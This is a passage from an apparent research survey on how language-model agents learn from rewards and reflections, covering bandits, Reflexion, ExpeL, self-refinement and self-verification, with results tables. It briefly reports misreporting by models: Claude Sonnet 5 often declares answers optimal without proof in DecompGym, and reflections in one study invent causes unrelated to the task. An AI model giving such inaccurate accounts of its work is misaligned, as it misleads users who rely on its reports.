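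Position mattered much more. When the highest-scoring attempt came last in the prompt, the model repeated it 13.2% of the time instead of 3.0% (an appendix gives 14.9%). Five extra copies of it raised the rate to 22.8%. Neither change produced a similar increase for the lowest-scoring attempt. Copying therefore depends on quality, but it's unclear whether the model relied on the label or recognised the better program by itself. Moving the best attempt to the end while also giving it a false label would show which, but Kwon and colleagues changed only one thing at a time.

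### Why a failed attempt comes back

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failure makes the same behaviour less likely. The REINFORCE rule changes the weights in proportion to (r − b), where r is the attempt's reward and b is usually the average reward. With one failure (r = 0) and one success (r = 1), the average is 0.5, so the failure gets a factor of −0.5, which pushes the policy away from it, and the success gets +0.5.

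A prompt has no such step. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, work out how attention could use scores, with a simplified single layer. Their layer adds up the past outputs, each weighted by its score:

new state = old state + (η/N) Σ rᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is a list of numbers representing output i, rᵢ is its score, N is the number of outputs and η sets the size of the change. The formula matches REINFORCE only if the average score is first subtracted from each score, and some other simplifying conditions hold. With raw scores, an output that scores 0 adds nothing to the change, so the model isn't pushed away from it.

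The attention that language models normally use is even less favourable, because its weights are always positive. In the version of the layer that uses it, output i gets the weight exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ), where τ is now a constant that sets how sharply the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, our failure gets a weight of 0.27 and our success 0.73, so the model still moves toward the failure, though less than toward the success. Kaneko and Baldwin prove only that attention *can* work this way, so this is a plausible explanation of the replay results, not an established one.

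The failed attempt was the model's own first idea, so the model was already likely to produce it before it went into the prompt. Now the prompt also contains a copy to continue from. In one prompt that Song and colleagues print, an agent playing ScienceWorld tries to dunk a cup into a sink, and the game replies that it doesn't recognize the action. The next attempt includes the same command and gets the same reply. The total scores for the two attempts were 71 and 69.

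A program can avoid much of this by using the scores to choose which attempts go in the prompt, instead of relying on the model to use them. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the model did better when the prompt contained the highest-scoring attempts than when it contained the lowest-scoring ones. Replacing the attempts with a written summary of what went wrong removed all the extra repetition.

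### Shuffled trajectories

If the reward contributes little, the benefit must come from the attempts, so Kwon and colleagues damaged the attempts. They shuffled all but the first and last actions of a trajectory, mixed two attempts line by line, or inserted a random token so that a program no longer ran.

| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
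| Attempts from an earlier run of the loop | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, middle part shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, two attempts mixed | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, random token inserted | 0.242 | not tested |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

ScienceWorld averages are negative because some mistakes carry a 100-point penalty. Damaged attempts worked about as well in the prompt as intact ones. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model recognises useful pieces, such as the right action or a line of code, and doesn't follow the order of events. This resembles what Min and colleagues found for random labels in classification.

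The programming results support this better than the ScienceWorld results. In ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task did about as well as attempts from the loop, and independent attempts did better than both. A shuffled record can easily match the original if the original wasn't helping much. The table also has no row for a prompt without attempts, so we can't tell from it how much any of the attempts helped.

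### Larger models and clearer labels

Kwon and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and some mid-sized commercial ones, none known to have more than 100 billion weights. They used ordinary prompts, so another wording might make models respond more to rewards. Their conclusions cover only raw attempts, not methods that turn attempts into written lessons, although they tried one such method for comparison. They did not test models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning, and did not fully explore cases where the reward conflicts with the model's default choice.

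One of their own results suggests that wording matters. In ScienceWorld, they replaced the numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". Flipping these words hurt performance, although flipping the numbers had not. This may be because a model can interpret the word "failure" more easily than it can judge whether 35 is a good score.

Kaneko and Baldwin found that scores had a stronger effect on larger models. They showed models eight earlier outputs with their scores and calculated how much more or less probable each output became. In a task where the model rewrites prompts for mathematics problems, the rank correlation between score and change in probability was 0.52 for a model with 4 billion weights, 0.61 for one with 8 billion and 0.74 for one with 70 billion. The correlation fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the scores among the outputs.

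That looks like good evidence that the scores matter, but the order of the outputs weakens it. They appeared in ascending order of score, so the best one always came last, where Kwon and colleagues found the strongest attraction. If the outputs kept their places when the scores were shuffled, position alone could produce a high correlation before the shuffle and none after it. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so it can be perfect even when the probabilities barely change.

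### Choosing between known and untried options

Learning from rewards also means trying things whose reward is still unknown. The standard test of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The agent has several "arms", each with a fixed average reward that it doesn't know. In each round it picks an arm and sees only that arm's reward. It has to explore enough to find the best arm and then exploit it by continuing to pick it.

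A greedy rule, which tries every arm once and then always picks the one with the best average so far, can permanently abandon the best arm. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with a 60% chance, four others give 1 with a 40% chance, and the reward is otherwise 0. The best arm gives 0 on its first try 40% of the time, and at least one of the others gives 1 on its first try 87% of the time. Both happen about 35% of the time, and the rule then never picks the best arm again because its average stays at 0.

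Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this bandit, with the whole history in the prompt. They counted how often a model or algorithm never chose the best arm in the last 50 of 100 rounds. This happened in 1% to 2% of runs for two standard algorithms, in 48% for the greedy rule, and in five of its ten runs for GPT-4 with a basic prompt. With some other prompts, GPT-4 had the opposite problem and kept choosing all arms about equally.

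The only combination of model and prompt that worked was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, asked it to reason first, and replaced the list of rounds with the number of times each arm had been chosen and its average payout. With the raw list, the model abandoned the best arm in 12% of 40 longer runs, compared with 3% with the summary.

### Current models as explorers

Newer models handle simple bandits much better, as long as the names of the arms contain no clues about the rewards. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three models on three arms that always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means always choosing the worst. The prompt gave the average reward of each arm. The table shows results for the version in which the prompt explicitly describes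 a bandit problem.

| Agent | Random names | Worst arm named "Highest" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm (UCB1) | 0.15 | unaffected |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.79 |

When the arms had random names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini and Qwen3 matched the standard algorithm. When the names were misleading, Qwen3 and OLMo mostly stuck with the arm that sounded best. A single payout of 50 from another arm would have corrected them, but they seldom tried one. Gemini was less affected by misleading names, though its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing scenario where common knowledge suggested the wrong choice.

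This habit disappeared when the arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75. The models explored far more, even though the gaps between arms were the same. They seem to learn which rewards count as poor from how people use numbers in the training text. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are rough.

Language models still do poorly on a larger and noisier problem. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulates a laboratory that can make 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 protein-like candidates. Every measurement has an error of about 7%, so a high reading may be luck. Each measurement can test a new candidate or repeat an old one. On the main test, simple scripted rules spent 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75% to 94%, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14%. All five models ended up with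 a worse candidate than the simplest rule did.

The three models that repeated measurements most still spent half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact, so they were not repeating only out of caution. Most new candidates they proposed were unusable. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, they repeated less, and on one protein two of the models found much better candidates. They may repeat old candidates because that is easier than proposing new ones that work. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the record of orders and readings in the prompt, so the results may not apply to agents with more support.

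### Posterior sampling

One good way to explore is to act on a random guess that fits the evidence. Suppose button A has paid out 6 times in 10 tries and button B once in 2. A greedy agent always presses A. But two tries are little evidence about B, and if every payout rate was equally likely at the start, there is a 38% chance that B is the better button. In each round, Thompson sampling draws a possible payout rate for each button from its current beliefs and presses the one with the higher draw, so here it presses B with 38% probability. Statisticians call beliefs updated on the data the *posterior*, so an agent that acts this way is a posterior sampler.

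Theorists have shown that the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the network that Lee and colleagues trained to name the best action, becomes a posterior sampler under ideal conditions. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, checked whether this holds for networks trained in practice. They tested two properties that every posterior sampler must have:

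- Only the relevant totals matter. In a simple bandit, these are how often the agent chose each arm and what the arm paid overall, so changing the order of past rounds must not change the next choice.
- The agent can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. If it imagines future rounds according to its own beliefs, its choice probabilities after those rounds must on average equal its present ones.

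The original network and two variants failed the first test in every setting. The original can't predict rewards, so the second test applied only to the variants, which failed it in nearly every setting. Designing a network to ignore order didn't fix the other violations. One variant still got about as much reward as Thompson sampling in one kind of bandit, so an agent can explore well without being an exact posterior sampler. The first test used 5,000 simulated problems and the second used 5,000 imagined continuations of a single starting record, so both could detect very small violations.

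These were small networks trained on bandits, so the results don't directly apply to general language models. But Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck, Wang and Holmes that found similar violations in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time. Krishnamurthy's experiment also suggests that GPT-4 was not acting as a posterior sampler, because it treated a raw list of rounds differently from a summary of that list, and a posterior sampler would treat them alike.

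### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

Nobody in this debate finds that models ignore rewards completely. Kwon and colleagues measured a small effect in the right direction, and Song and colleagues found that removing rewards hurts performance. Their experiments used different models, tasks, instructions and measures of success. Song and colleagues mostly reported the score of the best attempt so far, which can rise through luck as well as learning.

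I think the biggest difference is how much the reward adds to what the model can already see.

In a programming problem, a model can read its earlier program and judge it without seeing the score. In a bandit whose arms have random names, only the payouts reveal which arm is best, so Gemini and Qwen3 must have used them to match the standard algorithm. However, the models were given the averages and had only three arms to compare.

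The unseen abstracts lie between these cases and would make a good test. The model can't tell from its own draft how close it is to the real abstract, so the score adds information. Researchers could fix a set of drafts in random order, so that good ones don't always come last, and show them with true, flipped or shuffled scores, or with none. They would then compare the average quality of the next draft, at a fixed length, across models from a few billion weights to the largest available.

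If models learn from the reward, flipped scores should make the next draft worse than no scores, and shuffled scores should remove most of the gain. If they mainly imitate what the prompt contains, the results should be about the same with true, flipped, shuffled or no scores. If the results differ only in the largest models, that would reconcile much of the evidence from both sides.

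## Reflection loops with outside feedback

When a prompt contains a model's failed attempts, the model tends to repeat them. A reflection loop replaces the raw record with a short text in which the model explains what went wrong and what to change. The loop is more reliable when something other than the model, such as a game, a set of tests or a simulator, decides whether an attempt succeeded. But the model still has to work out why it failed, and it can get that wrong.

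### The Reflexion algorithm

Most later work builds on the loop that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reflexion*. The loop has four parts. The actor, a language model usually given a ReAct prompt, attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the reflection writer, also a language model, explains the failure, and the memory stores these explanations.

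1. The actor attempts the task, with any stored reflections in its prompt, and produces a trajectory.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory, often with nothing more than "success" or "failure".
3. If the attempt succeeded, or no attempts are left, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, the reflection writer reads the trajectory, the score and the memory, and writes down what went wrong and what to do next.
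5. The program adds this text to the memory and keeps only the latest one to three reflections, so that the prompt stays short.
6. The environment returns to its starting state, and the loop goes back to step 1.

### Two attempts with a mug and a lamp

Shinn and colleagues give an example from the household game ALFWorld, in which the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In its first attempt, the agent searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, where it saw a mug and a desk lamp. It took the mug and started looking for a lamp, although it had just seen one. It tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and the game returned "Nothing happens." It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one there, and tried twice to use it without effect. The attempt failed.

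In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. In the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded in three actions.

The reflection worked even though it misdiagnosed the mistake, which was walking away from the lamp. The order didn't matter, since the successful attempt also took the mug before using the lamp. The reflection helped by recording the lamp's location, which was still correct because the game puts everything back in the same place, but it would have been useless in a different room.

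### The results of 2023

Shinn and colleagues ran the loop on 134 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-3. The game signals only whether a task is complete, so a simple rule made the agent stop and reflect once it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. With reflections, the agent solved 130 tasks over 12 rounds of retrying. A comparison agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points behind.

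On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator told the model only whether its answer was right. When the model had the relevant text in its prompt, reflection raised accuracy by 14 points, and it did 8 points better than adding only the latest failed attempt to the prompt. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, reflection raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, it lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. The model wrote its own tests for both sets, and 16.3% of the MBPP solutions that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% for HumanEval.

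Reflection did not help on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at each of 100 requests because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. They suggest that WebShop requires more varied searching than the other tasks. In ALFWorld the agent can see its available actions, while in WebShop it has to think of a different query.

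### The benefit of simply trying again

A reflection loop gives the model more attempts, which help even without reflection. If a model solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts. A fair comparison therefore allows the same number of attempts for reflection and plain retrying.

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *VRL-Bench* with three small, current models. Every method continued from the same failed first attempt and had at most six attempts in total. The tasks came from WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on web pages. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

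| Tasks and model | Plain retry | Reflexion | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | 61% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 56% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | 58% |

Reflexion beat plain retrying with two of the models and lost with the third. Its 16-point gain on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano is too large to be luck, so the method can help on shopping tasks despite its failure in 2023. Of two later methods that keep a running sheet of advice, one beat plain retrying in two of the six settings and the other in five.

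Bai and colleagues' own method, VEX², has the model list several possible plans after a failure and divide its remaining attempts among them. In one case, the agent had failed to buy a foundation in the colour MN4. It kept the colour, which had worked, and assigned three of its five remaining attempts to a different product, two to rechecking the current product's options, and none to repeating the same purchase. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² did better than plain retrying in all six settings, though the two gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

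Bai and colleagues also reran ALFWorld with GPT-4o-mini and varied how often the agent saw its reflections. After six attempts, it had solved 76.1% of the tasks when it always saw them and 74.6% when it never did. This difference of two tasks is much smaller than the 22-point difference in 2023, although the model was different and had fewer attempts. The agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that the other missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. Reflections seem to guide the agent correctly on some tasks and commit it to a wrong explanation on others. When a program hid the reflections from a random quarter of the attempts, the agent solved 81.3% of the tasks.

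### Equal attempts and equal cost

For the same number of attempts, Reflexion uses more computation than plain retrying, because writing each reflection takes an extra call to the model and including it makes every later prompt longer. The 2025 paper *Are Retrials All You Need?* raises this objection and proposes retrying without reflection until an answer is right or the budget runs out.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, measured the costs. They collected 181 failed repairs by GPT-5.4 mini on 75 real bugs in Python projects, then retried each one from the original code with different information in the prompt. The last column is the share of failures fixed divided by the average cost of a retry.

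| Added to the prompt | Failures fixed | Cost per retry | Fixes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | $0.021 | 14 |
| Record of the failed attempt | 39% | $0.025 | 16 |
| Lesson written by the model | 37% | $0.030 | 12 |
| Lesson and extracted test results | 40% | $0.029 | 14 |

Each kind of information seemed to help, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The written lesson did no better than the record it summarised and cost more. For the same money, plain retrying fixed about as many bugs as reflection, at least on the first retry. A second plain retry would probably do worse because the remaining bugs are harder. In the study, 63 of the 181 failures were not fixed by any of the five kinds of retry.

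Including the earlier test results also made retries break other tests in the project more often, which reduced their apparent gains. A loop that checks only the previously failed tests can miss this.

Reflection did better in *DecompGym*, in which Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write programs for 81 optimization problems, each with a prescribed method. The evaluator ran each program, checked its answer, had GPT-6 Astra judge whether the code followed the method, and compared the result with the best possible value. A model's first program failed 119 times. One retry with reflection fixed 94 of these failures, and one plain retry fixed 67. After ten attempts, the totals were 117 and 110, so reflection mainly reduced the number of attempts needed.

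Reflection used more tokens for nine of the eleven models with comparable counts, but it did not always take more time. With Claude Sonnet 5, for example, average token use rose from 105,000 to 133,000 per problem, while the model's working time fell from 121 to 108 seconds. Whether reflection was worth using therefore depends on whether the user needs to save money or time.

Much of this advantage came from one model and one rule, which forbids a program from calling its answer optimal without proof. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 92 of the 96 violations. When Cheng and colleagues counted those answers as correct, the lead after one retry shrank from 27 problems to 8.

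### Rules drawn from many episodes

A Reflexion agent writes notes about one task and uses them only for that task. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) has an agent draw general rules from many tasks so that it can use them on its first attempt at a new one.

First, the agent works through a set of training tasks, retrying failed ones with Reflexion, and stores every trajectory. Second, a language model reads the trajectories and edits a list of rules. It looks either for the difference between a failure and a success on the same task, or for what several successes on different tasks have in common. It can add, edit, upvote, or downvote rules. A new rule starts with a count of two, upvotes and edits raise the count, and the program deletes the rule if the count falls to zero. Third, the agent gets one attempt at each test task, with the full list of rules and the most similar successful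 trajectories in its prompt.

One rule for ALFWorld was to consider an object's nature and typical use when searching for it. The agent had looked for a pan in drawers and cabinets, but with the rule it went straight to the stove. Unlike a note that the lamp is on desk 1, the rule also works in a kitchen the agent has never seen. But a rule is less precise, so the agent still has to work out how to apply it in each room.

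In the experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the actions and GPT-4 wrote the rules.

| Agent | HotPotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28% | 40% |
| Rules only | 36% | 50% |
| Similar successes only | 31% | 55% |
| Rules and similar successes | 39% | 59% |
| Reflexion, after three retries | 40% | 54% |

Rules helped more on the HotPotQA questions, and examples helped more in the household game ALFWorld, where the agent needs exact commands. With both, ExpeL did about as well in one attempt as Reflexion did in four. Adding three rounds of Reflexion raised ExpeL's result on ALFWorld from 59% to 64.2%. Rules could also carry over to a different kind of task. After GPT-4 adapted the HotPotQA rules to FEVER, a set of claims to verify, accuracy there rose from 63% to 70%.

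When Zhao and colleagues included the agent's own reflections in the material for writing rules, HotPotQA accuracy fell from 39% to 29%, almost back to where it started. They suspect that some reflections contained made-up explanations. The rule writer can find evidence of what made the difference by comparing a successful run with a failed one, but a reflection on a failure alone is only a guess.

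A wrong rule also does more damage than a wrong note, because the agent applies it to every task. *Learning Physical Principles from Interaction* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for robot planners designed to prevent this. The system tests a new principle, such as how a particular ball rolls on a surface, before storing it.

### Practice for a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis published the robot benchmark AA-Robotics-Sim in November 2026 in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*. A language model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and can write notes and code during practice. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants.

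For each task, the model first gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. The program then deletes everything except the files the model wrote, which may contain notes, code or instructions for particular skills. The model is tested in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, and starts each one afresh with a copy of those files. Because the scenes change, a note about where something stood doesn't help, and the model has to write something closer to ExpeL's rules.

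| Model | Test episodes completed, of 100 | Average score, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at the piano and abacus tasks and at fitting a part onto a cart. But no model could reliably load a dishwasher, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Five practice episodes were evidently not enough for either task.

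Every model takes the test after practising, so the benchmark score does not isolate the benefit of practice. Some of the 61 successes may have come from the notes and code, and others from skills the model already had. Running the same ten scenes with an empty folder would separate the two.

### Programs that improve from their scores

In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) replace a reinforcement learning algorithm with a reflection loop. In their method, PromptPO, the model writes a Python program that chooses the actions. Because the policy is ordinary code, it can make thousands of decisions without another call to the model.

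The model, Gemini 3 Pro, gets the source code of the reward function and a description of what the program can observe and which actions it can issue, but no description of how the environment responds to actions. It first writes a function that turns a trajectory into a few statistics, such as the smallest or average distance to a goal. Then, in each round, it writes ten candidate programs. The computer runs all ten, and the model receives the code of the best one with its rewards and statistics. It writes three or four sentences comparing that program with earlier ones, and this reflection goes into the next prompt along with the best programs so far.

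PromptPO matched or beat the best of several standard reinforcement learning algorithms in 15 of 19 environments. It needed fewer environment steps in 14 of them, and less than a tenth as many in 11. The step counts include only interaction with the environment, and the comparison favours the language model because it starts with knowledge from its training, while the other algorithms start from nothing. At one point the model reproduced a maze from the public documentation, so the researchers designed a new one.

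The reflections contributed less than these results suggest. In a family of random grid worlds, PromptPO found its best program in the first round, before receiving any feedback, by trying ten programs and keeping the best. In four robot arm tasks, it needed only one or a few rounds. But it clearly improved with feedback in the new maze, where a ball has to reach a distant goal.

All four losses were in MuJoCo, a set of simulated physics tasks such as making a one-legged robot hop. The actions in these tasks are torques, the turning forces at each joint. In the robot arm tasks, the program instead sets how far to move the gripper, and other software calculates the joint movements. For both kinds of task, the model wrote proportional controllers, which correct in proportion to the remaining error. If a gripper is 20 cm from a handle and the controller covers half the remaining distance each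 time, it moves 10 cm, then 5, then 2.5. This works well for reaching a handle, but a hopping robot has no single position to aim for, and the effect of a torque depends on the robot's weight, its speed and whether its foot is on the ground.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill attribute the losses to the fine control that torques require. The feedback probably made the problem harder, because a few statistics about a whole episode can't show which torque was wrong at which moment. They didn't test richer feedback. Berman and colleagues had some success with newer models that wrote programs to balance a four-legged robot, so the limit may not apply to every joint-control task.

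### What the feedback has to contain

A model is much more likely to find the right cause if the feedback identifies the step or requirement that failed. In DecompGym, GPT-6 Astra gave a reason whenever it rejected a program's method, and the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When a program's answer was merely not good enough, the feedback showed only that it had missed the target, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. Some of this difference may be due to problem difficulty, since the missed targets were concentrated in two of the nine problem families.

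In one problem, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 had to cut stock material into pieces with as little waste as possible. It found the best answer, 87 pieces of stock, but its program had considered only some of the possible cutting patterns and had not proved that this answer was the best possible. After an objection pointed out this gap, the model's next program checked a lower bound before calling the same answer optimal. The model never made this correction in ten attempts without reflection. Learning only whether the answer was right could not have shown the model what to change, because the answer was already right.

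Feedback that marks the faulty step helps a model correct its answer, and feedback that also explains the fault helps more. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models checked written solutions to problems. Retries corrected 39.2% of the wrong answers that the panel had flagged when the feedback only marked the faulty step, and 48.7% when it also explained the fault. The explanation also reduced the share of mistakenly flagged correct answers that became wrong on a retry, from 5.3% to 3.6%.

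Vague feedback leaves the model to invent an explanation, which then persists. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old Reflexion runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo on ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed a reflection, the model kept writing nearly the same one, and none of those 121 reflections mentioned the task's object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. Two of the 16 tasks took the agent seven and eight attempts with its reflections, but only one attempt each when the researchers erased them.

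Dixit and colleagues then used a program to find actions that led to "Nothing happens" or that the agent kept repeating, and to give them to the reflection writer with the task description. The correct object now appeared in 86% of the reflections, though restating the task may explain part of that rise. The agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no reflections, so a correct account of the failure doesn't help if the model can't act on it.

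Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may read an accurate error message and still blame the wrong cause, which can lead to the wrong repair. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of theorem proving, neither error messages nor reflections gave a clear advantage over a retry with only an instruction. For one of the two models, the most successful of the prompts with an error message was one that contained a wrong message.

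The model may also need to abandon its idea instead of repairing it. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, tested this on 400 grid puzzles. A model described the pattern it saw and wrote a program to apply it. The computer ran the program on the solved examples and returned the expected and actual grids. Letting the model revise its program with this precise feedback raised the share of puzzles solved by only 0.75 percentage points. Letting it look for a different pattern raised the share from 57.5% to 67.25%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.25 to $0.62.

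## Reflection loops in which the model judges itself

In the loops described so far, a game, a simulator or a set of tests determined whether an attempt had failed. Many tasks have no such check. An email has no tests to pass, and a robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf may get no error message. The model then has to judge its own attempt and decide what to fix and when to stop.

When a test confirms a right answer, the loop ends and the answer is kept. But a model that judges its own answers can reject a right one and replace it with a wrong one, or accept a wrong one and stop too early.

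### Self-Refine

The plain form of the loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model does everything, with a different prompt for each job:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. It reads the task and its answer, and writes feedback. The prompt includes examples of feedback that points to a particular phrase or line and proposes a change.
3. If the feedback contains a signal to stop, or the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in the experiments), the latest answer is the result.
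4. Otherwise the model rewrites the answer, with all its earlier answers and feedback in the prompt, and goes back to step 2.

In one example, the model wrote a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model then criticized its own program as slow, suggested the formula N(N+1)/2, and used it in the next version.

The gains depended heavily on the task. In comparisons of chat replies written by GPT-4, the refined version won 74.6% of the time. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words, its score rose from 15 to 45. Its score on school mathematics barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so there was rarely any criticism to act on. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain on mathematics exceeded five points, so the models could evidently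 fix some of their mistakes once they knew which answers were wrong.

### When a second look helps

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It then reviews all its answers, changes 10% of the right ones to wrong ones and corrects 20% of the wrong ones. It loses 7 right answers and gains 6, so 69 are right afterwards. The review lowers the score even though the model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one.

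In general, let a be the share of right first answers, h the share of right answers that the review spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − ah

The review raises accuracy when r/h > a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy before the review, r is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and h is the share of right answers it spoils. At 70% accuracy, r has to be more than 2.33 times h, so a model that spoils 10% of its right answers has to repair more than 23.3% of its wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, r has to be more than 19 times h. A review can therefore lower accuracy most in models that are already accurate, because they have many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to repair.

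The same condition can be written as a < r/(r + h), and in the example r/(r + h) is two thirds. If the rates stay the same, every further round moves the accuracy closer to this break-even point, so a model that starts above it keeps losing accuracy. A model that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, while the one that started at 70% falls to 69% and then to 68.3%.

An outside check that protects right answers reduces h, the share of right answers that reflection makes wrong, to zero, so any repair is a gain. Without such a check, h depends on how often the model judges a right answer to be wrong. The repair rate r depends on how often the model notices its mistakes and how often it can then find the right answer. A model that notices half its mistakes and can fix 40% of those has an r of 20%.

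### What the early successes relied on

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the loop on question sets where earlier work had reported large gains. They found that the earlier experiments had used the true answers to decide when to stop. They ran the loop both ways, with up to two rounds of review:

| Model and questions | First answer | Model decides alone | True answer ends the loop |
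|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Every model did worse when it had to judge its answers on its own. The largest drop was GPT-3.5's on the common-sense questions. These are multiple-choice questions whose wrong options look somewhat relevant, and asking the model to look for problems was often enough to make it switch answers. Feedback based on the true answer is also unusually helpful on these questions, because each time the model is told it is wrong, it can rule out one option.

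Huang and colleagues then reran Self-Refine's task of writing a sentence that includes many given words. Self-Refine's first prompt had left out instructions that appeared only in its feedback prompt, so part of the loop's gain came from supplying them. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and adding the Self-Refine loop lowered the score to 75.1.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, found the same two flaws in much of the literature. It concluded that no study up to May 2024 had shown a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Models could generally use reliable feedback but lacked the ability to produce it. Self-correction did work with reliable outside information or after extensive fine-tuning.

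The exceptions are tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If the task is to list politicians born in New York, the model can check each name by answering a separate question about where that person was born. Most decisions in a long episode are harder to split into separate checks like this.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on two kinds of puzzle and on planning, which is closer to the decisions an agent makes. The puzzles were the Game of 24 and colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points matched. The planning task was to work out how to rearrange stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), and a "mystery" version kept the same rules but used meaningless names. Each loop could run for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the number of problems solved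 out of 100.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks and replies yes or no | Same question up to 15 times, a program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

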